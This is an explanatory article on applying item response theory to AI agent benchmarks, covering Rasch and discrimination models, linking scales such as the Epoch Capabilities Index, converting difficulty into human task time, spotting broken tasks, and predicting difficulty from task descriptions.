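The simplest item response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, has one number for each agent and one for each task. If an agent has ability θ and a task has difficulty b, then

success probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

An agent's chance of success depends only on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. The chance is 50 percent when the two are equal, 73 percent when ability is 1 unit higher, and 88 percent when it is 2 units higher. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR places each task on the scale by how long it takes a person, while an item response model estimates the task's difficulty from the agents' results.

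Suppose three agents have attempted three tasks many times each, with these success rates:

| | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Agent B | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Agent C | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Let A's ability be 0. A succeeds on X half the time, so X also has a difficulty of 0. A succeeds on Y 27 percent of the time, so Y has a difficulty of 1, and on Z 12 percent of the time, so Z has a difficulty of 2. B succeeds on X 73 percent of the time, so its ability is 1, and C succeeds on X 88 percent of the time, so its ability is 2. These five results determine every ability and difficulty, and we can use the other four to test the formula. For example, B's ability equals Y's difficulty, so the formula predicts that B will succeed on Y half the time, which matches B's record.

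Real results never fit this neatly, so software looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the actual results most probable. In Rasch's model, each agent's expected number of successes under these values equals its actual number. So if every agent attempts every task equally often, the fitted abilities rank the agents in the same order as their success rates.

The model's advantage is that it puts agents and tasks on the same scale. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 security tasks, ran every agent four times on every task. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted model predicts success rates of 77, 61 and 42 percent for three tiers of agents. It also places 66 of the tasks (95 percent interval 48 to 78) above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that agent should solve each of them less than half the time.

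### Tasks that separate agents sharply

Rasch's model assumes that success rises equally fast with ability on every task. A common extension gives each task a second number, its discrimination a:

success probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A high discrimination means that a small difference in ability makes a large difference to success. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which treats each whole benchmark as one task, gives both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale. But WeirdML's discrimination is 0.08, while ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

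| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for the model with an ability of 140 and easier for the model with an ability of 150. Their equal difficulty means only that a model needs the same ability to score 50 percent on either.

*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can get different abilities if their mistakes fall on questions with different discriminations. This may be hard to explain to a developer whose agent solved as many tasks as a rival but ranks below it. On SWE-bench Verified, however, Bulut found that the two-number model gave almost the same abilities as Rasch's model (a correlation of 0.995), though it fitted the results better even after a penalty for its extra numbers.

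### Collecting the results

To build a difficulty scale from real results, an evaluator starts with a table that has a row for each agent and a column for each task. Bulut's table contained 83,000 results from 166 runs on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Bulut excluded two other runs because their files were faulty. One was reported to have solved 69.6 percent of the tasks, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Including the two runs would have made the apparent effect of particular pairings of model and scaffold more than five times as large. Only 41 runs had a reported overall score that Bulut could check against the file, so similar faults may remain in the others.

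The evaluator also has to decide how to treat blank cells, where an agent didn't attempt a task. Bulut followed the leaderboard's rule and counted them as failures. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026), a study of what makes bugs hard for agents to repair, left them out. If an agent's run crashed halfway through a benchmark, counting the remaining tasks as failures would make the agent look weak and those tasks look hard.

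Difficulty estimates can be unreliable when there are too few agents. A benchmark may have a few dozen agents and thousands of tasks, while school tests often have thousands of students and a few dozen questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four fitting methods under 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable difficulties and rankings when there were few agents or their abilities were unevenly spread.

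Jiang and colleagues recommend that evaluators simulate results from their fitted model and check whether they can recover the values used in the simulation. When Bulut did this with leaderboards of a few dozen agents, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. However, the simulated agents fit the model's assumptions, and real agents may not.

### Anchors and links

If we add 10 to every ability and difficulty in the example, agent C's ability and task Z's difficulty both become 12. The gap between them is still 0, and no prediction changes. The results therefore can't determine where the scale's zero should be, so the evaluator has to choose where to put it.

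*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) fitted Rasch's model to 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks and set the agents' average ability to 0. Every difficulty then depends on which agents are in the data. In the example, the average ability is 1, so moving it to 0 gives X, Y and Z difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. If a fourth agent with an ability of 5 on the original scale joins, the average rises to 2 and the difficulties become −2, −1 and 0. The tasks look easier although they haven't changed. Anchoring the scale to particular agents or tasks avoids this.

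When the model includes discrimination, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. The evaluator must therefore fix two points, as the Celsius scale traditionally did with the freezing and boiling points of water, and the result is at best an interval scale.

Agents that have taken two different tests can link the tests' scales. Suppose separate fits give agent M an ability of 1 on the first test's scale and 3 on the second's, and agent N abilities of 2 and 5. One unit on the first scale then equals two on the second, and a value v on the second scale becomes (v − 1)/2 on the first, so a task with a difficulty of 7 on the second scale has a difficulty of 3 on the first. Tasks that appear in both tests can link the scales instead. In practice, evaluators usually fit all the results together, which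 has the same effect.

The link depends on the shared agents being about equally good at both tests. If M and N had memorised some of the second test's answers, they would score higher on it than their general ability warranted, and all its tasks would look too easy on the common scale.

### One scale for 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known scale of this kind for language models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and models tested on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks together. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method treats each benchmark as a single task and each score as a success rate, so it estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks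 but not of the tasks within them.

Combining benchmarks lets researchers compare models from different years. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on a hard mathematics benchmark, and two recent models would both get nearly full marks on an old one, so neither benchmark could show which model in its pair was better. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty connect the easy and hard ones on a single scale.

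Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the extremes carry little information about ability. All the values come from one joint fit, so a model's score can change slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

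Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well. When scores are near zero, tiny differences in score imply large differences in difficulty. With a discrimination of 1, a score of 1 percent puts the benchmark's difficulty 4.6 units above the model's ability, and a score of 0.1 percent puts it 6.9 units above. One or two lucky answers could account for the difference between those scores.

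Equal steps on the index may also not mean equal gains in capability. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The equal steps do come from the choice of curve. Epoch AI uses a logistic curve, which is why a 10-point gain multiplies a model's expected odds on a given benchmark by the same amount anywhere on the scale. A different S-shaped curve could stretch one end of the scale while leaving the models in nearly the same order. Claims that one model is ahead of another are therefore safer than claims that progress has sped up.

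### Converting difficulty into human time

A difficulty of 3 means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, convert fitted difficulties into estimates of how long a person would take. They combined results on five collections:

- METR's 170 tasks
- SWE-bench Verified
- MLE-bench, which uses machine learning competitions
- GDPval, which covers work from 44 occupations
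- Cybench, which consists of security challenges

They had results for 51 percent of the possible agent-task pairs and fitted the model that includes discrimination to all of these results at once.

METR's tasks come with records of how long they took people, so Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the tasks' difficulty to the logarithm of those times. The line accounted for 81 percent of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 took a person 10 minutes, a task of difficulty 2 would take about 51 minutes and a task of difficulty 3 about 115.

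On Cybench, where human competitors' times are known, the conversion's estimate was between half and twice the actual time for 92.3 percent of the tasks. But the estimates accounted for only 45 percent of the variation in times, and the test left out every task that no model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates rose across the four bands of repair time and matched them much better than guesses that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the bug reports.

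MLE-bench shows how the required result affects difficulty. Liu and colleagues counted each competition as three tasks: making a valid submission, beating the median competitor and winning a medal. Most of the estimated times for a medal fell between 4 and 64 hours, while some valid submissions took less than a minute. Medals were bound to rate as harder because every submission that wins a medal is also valid, but the gap could have been much smaller.

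Using these estimates, Liu and colleagues found that the time horizons of the best models doubled about every six months, close to METR's figure. This result, which they call independent validation, is only partly independent because the conversion to minutes comes from METR's own tasks. The collections also have few models in common. Of the 14 models listed with results on METR's tasks, six also had results on SWE-bench Verified, and none had results on GDPval or MLE-bench. The estimated times for those last two collections therefore depend on a chain of comparisons through other agents.

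The straight line may also fit badly over the range of times where it is needed most. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty on METR's tasks hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and most of the estimated times for SWE-bench Verified fall between a minute and an hour. Where difficulty hardly changes with time, a small error in a task's difficulty causes a large error in the time estimated from it.

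### Do different agents find the same tasks hard?

A single difficulty for each task makes sense only if roughly the same tasks are hard for different agents. Lee and colleagues checked this with 125 agents that had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They split the agents into two groups in four different ways and calculated each task's failure rate within each group. When every agent has attempted every task, failure rates rank the tasks in the same order as difficulties fitted with Rasch's model.

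| Groups compared | Rank correlation between difficulties |
|---|---|
| 12 agents with OpenAI models and 9 with Anthropic models, all in the same scaffold | 0.808 |
| 41 agents in that scaffold and 84 in others | 0.914 |
| Earlier and later submissions | 0.921 |
| Agents with lower and higher overall success rates | 0.894 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the tasks identically. The correlation between OpenAI and Anthropic is the lowest partly because the groups are small. Nine agents can produce only ten different failure rates, so many of the 500 tasks are tied.

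These high correlations support using one scale for SWE-bench Verified. They don't show that one scale would work for more varied agents or tasks, since all of these agents use language models to repair Python code. Tasks with faulty tests probably also raise the correlations, because every group tends to fail them. A task's rank can therefore be stable across groups even if it has little to do with programming skill.

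The order of the tasks can also stay the same while the failure rates fall. If 60 percent of agents failed to repair a bug in one year, only 20 percent might fail two years later. To compare failure rates across four sets of tasks, Lee and colleagues used two agents that had results on all of them, one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one with GPT-4o. They used these agents' results to determine how much to adjust the estimates for each set, as in the linking example above.

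### Tasks that nobody solves

Bulut's data include 27 tasks, out of 500, that no agent solved. The results alone can't give these tasks a finite difficulty, because a higher difficulty always makes the failures more probable and so fits the results better. According to Rasch's formula, an agent with an ability of 2 fails 98.2 percent of the time if the difficulty is 6, and 99.97 percent of the time if it is 10. If every agent solves a task, a lower difficulty always fits better, so the results again give no finite value.

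Some evaluators leave these tasks out, as Liu and colleagues did in their Cybench test, or mark them separately, as in *CWE-bench*. Leaving them out avoids meaningless numbers but may also remove the hardest tasks.

Another solution is a prior distribution, an assumption made before looking at the results about how difficulties are spread. Krsteski and Meyer assume a bell curve centred on zero. This makes very high difficulties unlikely, and the estimate settles where the assumption balances the evidence from the failures.

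Suppose ten agents with an ability of 0 each fail a task once. The most probable difficulty is about 2.2 if the prior's bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 3.3 if the standard deviation is 3. With the narrower curve and a hundred failures, it rises to about 4.0. The prior makes it possible to include the task in the fit, but the resulting difficulty depends heavily on the standard deviation the evaluator assumes. The evaluator knows only that the task is probably well above the agents' level, and reporting that would be more honest than reporting a precise difficulty.

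### Hard or broken?

A task also gets a high difficulty if no agent can pass it because its grader is faulty. Krsteski and Meyer note that fitted difficulty can reflect whether a task is feasible, how strict its grader is and how familiar the agents are with it. Evaluators therefore have to check for broken tasks before they trust the highest difficulty estimates.

One sign of a bad task is that success on it is only weakly correlated with success on the other tasks. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists two common causes: a wrong answer key, and a question that depends on something other than the ability being tested, such as a quirk of formatting. Either can make strong agents fail while weaker ones succeed.

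Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for this pattern with a statistical model that gives every question a ceiling, the success rate that even an arbitrarily capable AI model can't exceed. They fit each question once with the ceiling at 1, which suits a hard question with a correct key because stronger models do better on it, and once with the ceiling at 0, which suits a wrong key because stronger models match it less often. If the ceiling of 0 fits better, the key is probably wrong.

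They applied this to about 21,000 multiple-choice questions and 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent had wrong answer keys, not counting questions with no single best answer. GPT-5.4 judged which keys were wrong by combining the verdicts of several strong models, which is less reliable than a check by human experts. Just counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5 percent.

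This method works less well for agent tasks. On a multiple-choice question with a wrong key, a weak model can match the key by making the same mistake. But if a hidden test requires a function name that isn't in the bug report, weak and strong agents all fail, and the results look the same as for a very hard bug. Telling the two apart requires reading the tests, as reviewers did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

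Broken tasks can still help catch agents that have seen the answers. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to judge other models' answers matched 78 percent of the wrong answer keys they had detected, while similar models matched 38 percent. The first model may have seen the benchmark questions during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but the results alone can't show which.

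### Several abilities instead of one

A single scale assumes that a better agent is better at everything. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with those their method predicted and found signs that this isn't quite true. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Giving each benchmark one difficulty for all models hides these differences.

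The problem is worse when the scale includes people. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) points out that most people get nearly full marks on the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many language models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can represent both. The article therefore gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four weights that state how much each ability matters. In a simplified version with two abilities,

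success probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))).

Suppose a person has an ability of 3 in puzzles and 0 in science, and a language model has 0 in puzzles and 3 in science. On a benchmark of difficulty 1.5 that depends only on puzzle ability, with a weight of 1, the person succeeds 82 percent of the time and the language model 18 percent. On a science benchmark of the same difficulty, the figures are reversed.

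The version with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than the version with one, but it required more assumptions. Scores were available for only 6 percent of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and without further assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The article therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases of a model tend to improve on older ones. All ten fits then produced the same four abilities, but four of the fits still placed the human groups and some of the older or smaller models differently. These differences shifted the forecast dates for AI overtaking people by months or years.

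The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which is unrealistic for some tasks. An agent that can't read the screen may fail a computer task however well it reasons. The article describes a version in which a test-taker needs every relevant ability at once, but the calculations for it didn't converge.

### Choosing the next task

An adaptive test needs fewer tasks because it chooses ones near the agent's estimated ability. In Rasch's model, the information a trial gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is 0.25 when the agent has an even chance of success, but only about 0.045 when the task is three units too easy or too hard. The evaluator would need about 138 tasks that far from the agent's ability to learn as much as from 25 at the agent's level.

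Bulut simulated adaptive tests of different lengths. The table shows how closely the estimated abilities correlated with those from all 500 tasks.

| Number of tasks | Chosen adaptively | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

An evaluator who has to run the same fixed set of tasks on every agent can still get more than half of the benefit of adaptive testing by taking the tasks' difficulty into account. With 25 random tasks, doing so reduced the average error in the estimated success rate from 7.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Choosing the tasks adaptively reduced it further, to 3.2.

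Broken tasks could distort results more in an adaptive test than in a full one. They look hard, so the procedure will tend to give them to the strongest agents, and in a test of 25 tasks, a few undeserved failures can considerably lower an agent's estimated ability. Evaluators should therefore check the hardest tasks first.

An adaptive test also can't use a new task until other agents have attempted it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) points out that standard item response models can score only the agents and tasks already in the data.

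## Can difficulty be predicted from the task description?

An item response model can't estimate the difficulty of a newly written task because the task has no results yet, and collecting results is expensive. Krsteski and Meyer consider a benchmark of 100 tasks with ten trials each. At 100,000 tokens per trial, running the benchmark would take 100 million tokens, while predicting difficulty from the task descriptions would take about 4 million. Evaluators could use such predictions to discard tasks that are too easy before running any trials, and developers could use them to pick training tasks that an agent solves only some of the time.

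### Rating what a question demands

One way to predict difficulty is to rate how much of each ability a question requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced 18 scales for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The version published in *Nature* (2026) uses the same scales and data and reports the same main results.

A question's rating on a scale is its demand level, which runs from 0 (the question doesn't require the ability) to 5+. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. For example, in one psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The question of where Sally will look for the marble (in the basket) may have a demand level of 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

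The other two scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Volume reflects how long a competent person needs to read and complete the question. Ten easy additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, have a higher volume than one addition but require the same level of quantitative reasoning. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or websites, from which a model could have memorised it. Each question also has an unguessability value, the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 percent when there are four options.

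Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each scale that describes every level and gives three example questions per level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. People who hadn't worked on the project might agree less with GPT-4o.

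A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, estimated from questions whose level on that scale is at least as high as on any other. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62 percent of the questions used to estimate it. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40 percent but leave its ability at 4.3. Other models' results don't affect the estimate either, as they would in an item response model.

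Demand levels can also explain why a model does well on one mathematics benchmark and badly on another. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It answered 90.5 percent of questions correctly on GSM8K, where a typical question has levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. It answered only 13.3 percent correctly on OlymMATH Hard, where typical levels are around 4 or 5.

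### Predicting success from the ratings

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's demand levels and unguessability. They scored each classifier by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the classifier gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

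The table compares this classifier with two others that used the text of the questions. One was a small Llama model trained to predict success. The other used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. The averages give more weight to the models that answered more questions correctly.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
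| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The demand levels predicted no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but they predicted better on new ones. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the demand-level classifier for one model took about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while training Llama took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

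Predictions for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, got much worse on new benchmarks. The AUC for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new ones, while GPT-4o's fell less, from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84 percent of the collection correctly. Today's best models are much stronger than o1, so predicting their failures would require many more questions at level 5 and above.

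The scales also cover only text questions with answers that are easy to check. Someone could use the rubrics to rate the kernS bug report, but its text doesn't show how hard it is to find the faulty line in SymPy's code.

### How many people could answer it?

Zhou and colleagues designed the levels so that about a tenth as many people would succeed at each level as at the one below, but they treated this as a rule of thumb and didn't test it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to replace it with an estimate for each ability. They describe the share of the world's population that would succeed at level L as

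share = √B × B^(−L),

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, the share is 32 percent at level 1, 3.2 percent at level 2 and 0.32 percent at level 3.

To estimate the bases, Romero and colleagues used questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and a public reasoning test called ICAR. Each question came with the success rate of the group that had taken it, but these groups weren't typical of the world's population. The researchers therefore gave language models the question, its answer, the group's success rate and a description of the group. They asked the models to estimate how many people in the world would succeed, accounting for differences in age, schooling and language.

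Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues could only test a smaller extrapolation. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked for the rate among everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points if the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate.

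On TIMSS, the estimates were off by an average of 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own rates correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so the language models made these estimates worse. Estimating a rate for the whole world is a much larger step, and Romero and colleagues warn that the models may treat Western education as the norm.

The estimated bases are about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. Going from level 1 to level 3 would therefore divide the share of people who succeed by about 1,000 for volume but only about 26 for knowledge. For comprehension, a higher level would hardly reduce the share. These figures are rough, but they are a good reason not to treat level 4 on one scale as equal to level 4 on another. If an agent has an ability of 4 in both knowledge and attention, its attention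 could be far rarer among people than its knowledge.

### Learning from tasks that agents have tried

Another approach starts with tasks whose difficulty is known from agents' successes and failures, and looks for features that correlate with high difficulty. *Agent psychometrics*, a paper from MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the company Fulcrum, did this for four coding benchmarks. A language model rated each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy it is to check the result. The paper then predicted difficulty from a weighted sum of these ratings and embeddings of the task's text.

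The table shows the AUC on tasks left out of the training data. The baseline predicts an agent's success from its average success rate alone, and the last column uses the difficulties fitted to the agents' actual results.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Predicted difficulty | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
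| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The predictions closed about half of the gap between the baseline and the fitted difficulties on SWE-bench Verified, but only 30 percent on Terminal-Bench. When the researchers held out a whole benchmark, the best AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO. They describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

Besides the task description, the language model that rated the tasks could read the existing code, as well as the hidden tests and the correct solution, which agents never see. On SWE-bench Verified, this extra material raised the AUC of its ratings from 0.786 to 0.845. On GSO, the solution mattered most, perhaps because it is hard to tell from a request to speed up a program how much of the program has to change. On Terminal-Bench, ratings based on the description alone were almost as good as those based on all the material.

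### A high score for knowing nothing

Krsteski and Meyer warn that a predictor can get a high AUC without using any information about the tasks. Suppose a strong agent succeeds in 80 percent of trials and a weak agent in 20 percent of trials on the same tasks. The predictor rates the strong agent higher but gives every task the same difficulty. If we pick one success and one failure at random, there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent chance that the success belongs to the strong agent and the failure to the weak one. The predictor ranks these pairs correctly. In another 32 percent of pairs, both trials belong to the same agent, so the predictor scores them equally and each pair counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

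In Krsteski and Meyer's data on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, assigning every task the same difficulty gave an AUC of 0.715. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark gave 0.806, although that average can't distinguish harder from easier tasks within a benchmark. The fitted difficulties gave 0.937.

The AUC of 0.841 for SWE-bench Verified should therefore be compared with the baseline of 0.718, not with 0.5. Zhou and colleagues avoided differences between agents by training a separate classifier for each model, but they mixed questions from easy and hard benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 99 percent of questions correctly on a date arithmetic benchmark and 27 percent on a chemistry benchmark. A classifier could get a fairly high AUC by recognising such differences between benchmarks, even if it ranked the questions within each one badly.

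To avoid both problems, Krsteski and Meyer measured each task's difficulty relative to the other tasks in its benchmark. They then calculated the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty.

| Information used | Similar tasks in the training data | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

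Entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. If the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, the entropy is 1 bit, and if one of them has a probability of 99 percent, it is 0.08 bits. Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write reasoning about each task without attempting the task in its environment. They then ran this reasoning through a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and recorded its entropy at every token. The full set of features also included the entropy from four more models, the differences between the models, and information about the text and the benchmark.

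The way entropy varied through the text was more informative about difficulty than its average. One unexpected condition near the end may make a task hard while hardly changing the average. Adding more models improved predictions for familiar benchmarks but not consistently for unseen ones, perhaps because the predictor learned the wording of particular benchmarks.

### When the prediction is wrong

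Once agents have attempted a task, an evaluator can compare the task's fitted difficulty with its predicted difficulty. If the task was much harder than predicted, it may be impossible or have a faulty grader. If it was much easier, the agents may have memorised the answer or found a shortcut.

Krsteski and Meyer illustrate this with two Django bugs from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI discussed in its audit. Their method predicted almost the same difficulty for both, 0.05 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. The first bug report left out necessary information, and agents succeeded in only 9 percent of trials. Its fitted difficulty was 1.46, which is 1.41 above the prediction. OpenAI had cited the second bug as an example of contamination, meaning a model had seen the answer in its training data. Agents fixed it in 72 percent of trials, and its fitted difficulty was −0.51, which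 is 0.56 below the prediction.

Both gaps are in the expected direction, but the second is too small to stand out. The correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty is about 0.4, so most of the variation in difficulty remains unexplained, and a typical gap is about 0.9 standard deviations. If the gaps follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of all tasks will be easier than predicted by at least as much as the second gap, while only about 6 percent will be harder than predicted by at least as much as the first. An evaluator could still use large gaps to decide which tasks to inspect first.

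A better predictor could also hide some of these faults. If it is given the hidden tests, and they require a function name missing from the bug report, it may correctly predict that agents will fail. The gap between predicted and actual difficulty would then be small even though the task is broken. For finding faults, it may be better to base the prediction only on the information available to the agent.

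### Choosing which tasks to try

A rank correlation of 0.399 is high enough to help choose among draft tasks. If a designer wants the hardest 100 of 500 drafts, a random choice of 100 would include about 20 of them. Choosing the 100 with the highest predicted difficulty would include about 39, if difficulties follow a bell curve. With the correlation of 0.225 for an unseen benchmark, it would include about 30. Testing the chosen drafts first would save money, but most of the hardest 100 would not be among them.

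Results on unseen benchmarks also vary widely. In a similar analysis, Krsteski and Meyer's method correctly ordered 60 percent of task pairs by difficulty on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The standard deviation across benchmarks was 10 percentage points, so on some benchmarks the predictions were probably no better than chance. When the training data included tasks from the same benchmark, the method ordered 68 percent of pairs correctly. A designer should therefore run agents on some of the draft tasks and use those results to predict the difficulty of the rest.

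Even a perfect ranking of this kind wouldn't show how many of the tasks an agent could solve. Krsteski and Meyer's predictions compare a task only with others in its benchmark, so the hardest task in an easy benchmark can get the same value as the hardest task in a difficult one. A description also may not reveal problems that trials would, such as a computer with too little memory or a program the agent needs that won't start.

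Predictions can also reduce the number of trials needed to measure a new agent. *Agent psychometrics* estimated how much the language model and the scaffold each contribute to an agent's ability, then added the two estimates to predict the ability of new combinations. Before a new combination had attempted any task, the prediction was off by 0.79 units on average. Without the prediction, an evaluator who chose tasks at random needed about ten trials to be as accurate. After about 40 trials, starting from the prediction no longer made much difference.

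## What happens to difficulty when tasks are mixed or split?

Most benchmarks combine several kinds of task. The difficulty of the combination depends both on how hard each kind is and on how much the kinds have in common. One method may work for all of them, or an agent may need a separate method for each. Hernández-Orallo analyses this by mixing tasks at random and asking how hard it is to find a policy for the mixture.

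### Drawing each trial at random

In a mixture of two tasks, each trial comes from task 1 with probability α and otherwise from task 2. If an evaluator mixes the dot task with sudokus and sets α to 0.7, about 70 percent of the trials will show dots, in no fixed order. Decomposition does the reverse, splitting a task into two tasks that would recreate the original if mixed in the right proportion. For example, addition can be split into sums that require carrying, like 27 + 45, and sums that don't, like 23 + 45.

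An agent's expected score on a mixture is the weighted average of its expected scores on the parts, so the parts need comparable scoring scales. Suppose scores range from 0 to 0.1 on task 1 and from 0.5 to 1 on task 2. In an even mixture, going from the worst score to the best on task 1 raises the mixture's average by 0.05, while doing so on task 2 raises it by 0.25. Task 2 therefore counts five times as much, although each task supplies half the trials.

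Averages across real tasks have the same problem. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) scored school mathematics by the percentage of correct answers and translation by BLEU, which measures how much wording a translation shares with a reference translation. A BLEU score of 34 out of 100 may be respectable, but solving 34 percent of the mathematics problems is not, so their average means little.

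Even after all scores are stretched to the range from 0 to 1, 0.8 might be easy to reach on one task and hard on the other. Hernández-Orallo suggests giving each task its own tolerance, so that acceptable policies for both are about equally hard to find. The evaluator could instead transform the scores so that a single tolerance has this effect. According to Hernández-Orallo, after any transformation that keeps scores in the same order, some tolerance will accept the same policies as before.

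If every trial scores 0 or 1, changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect how policies rank by average score, but it can if there are scores in between. Suppose policy A always scores 0.6, while policy B scores 0 or 1 with equal probability and averages 0.5. A pass mark of 0.55 accepts only A. If the evaluator squares every score, A averages 0.36 and B still averages 0.5, so any pass mark that accepts A also accepts B. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to them, keeps the ranking the same.

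### Passing without the hard part

A loose tolerance lets an agent neglect the harder part of a mixture. Suppose an easy policy scores 0.8 on task 1, but only a much more complex one could score 0.8 on task 2. An agent can use the easy policy for task 1 and another easy policy for task 2 that scores only 0.4. Its average on an even mixture is 0.6, which is acceptable if the tolerance is 0.4.

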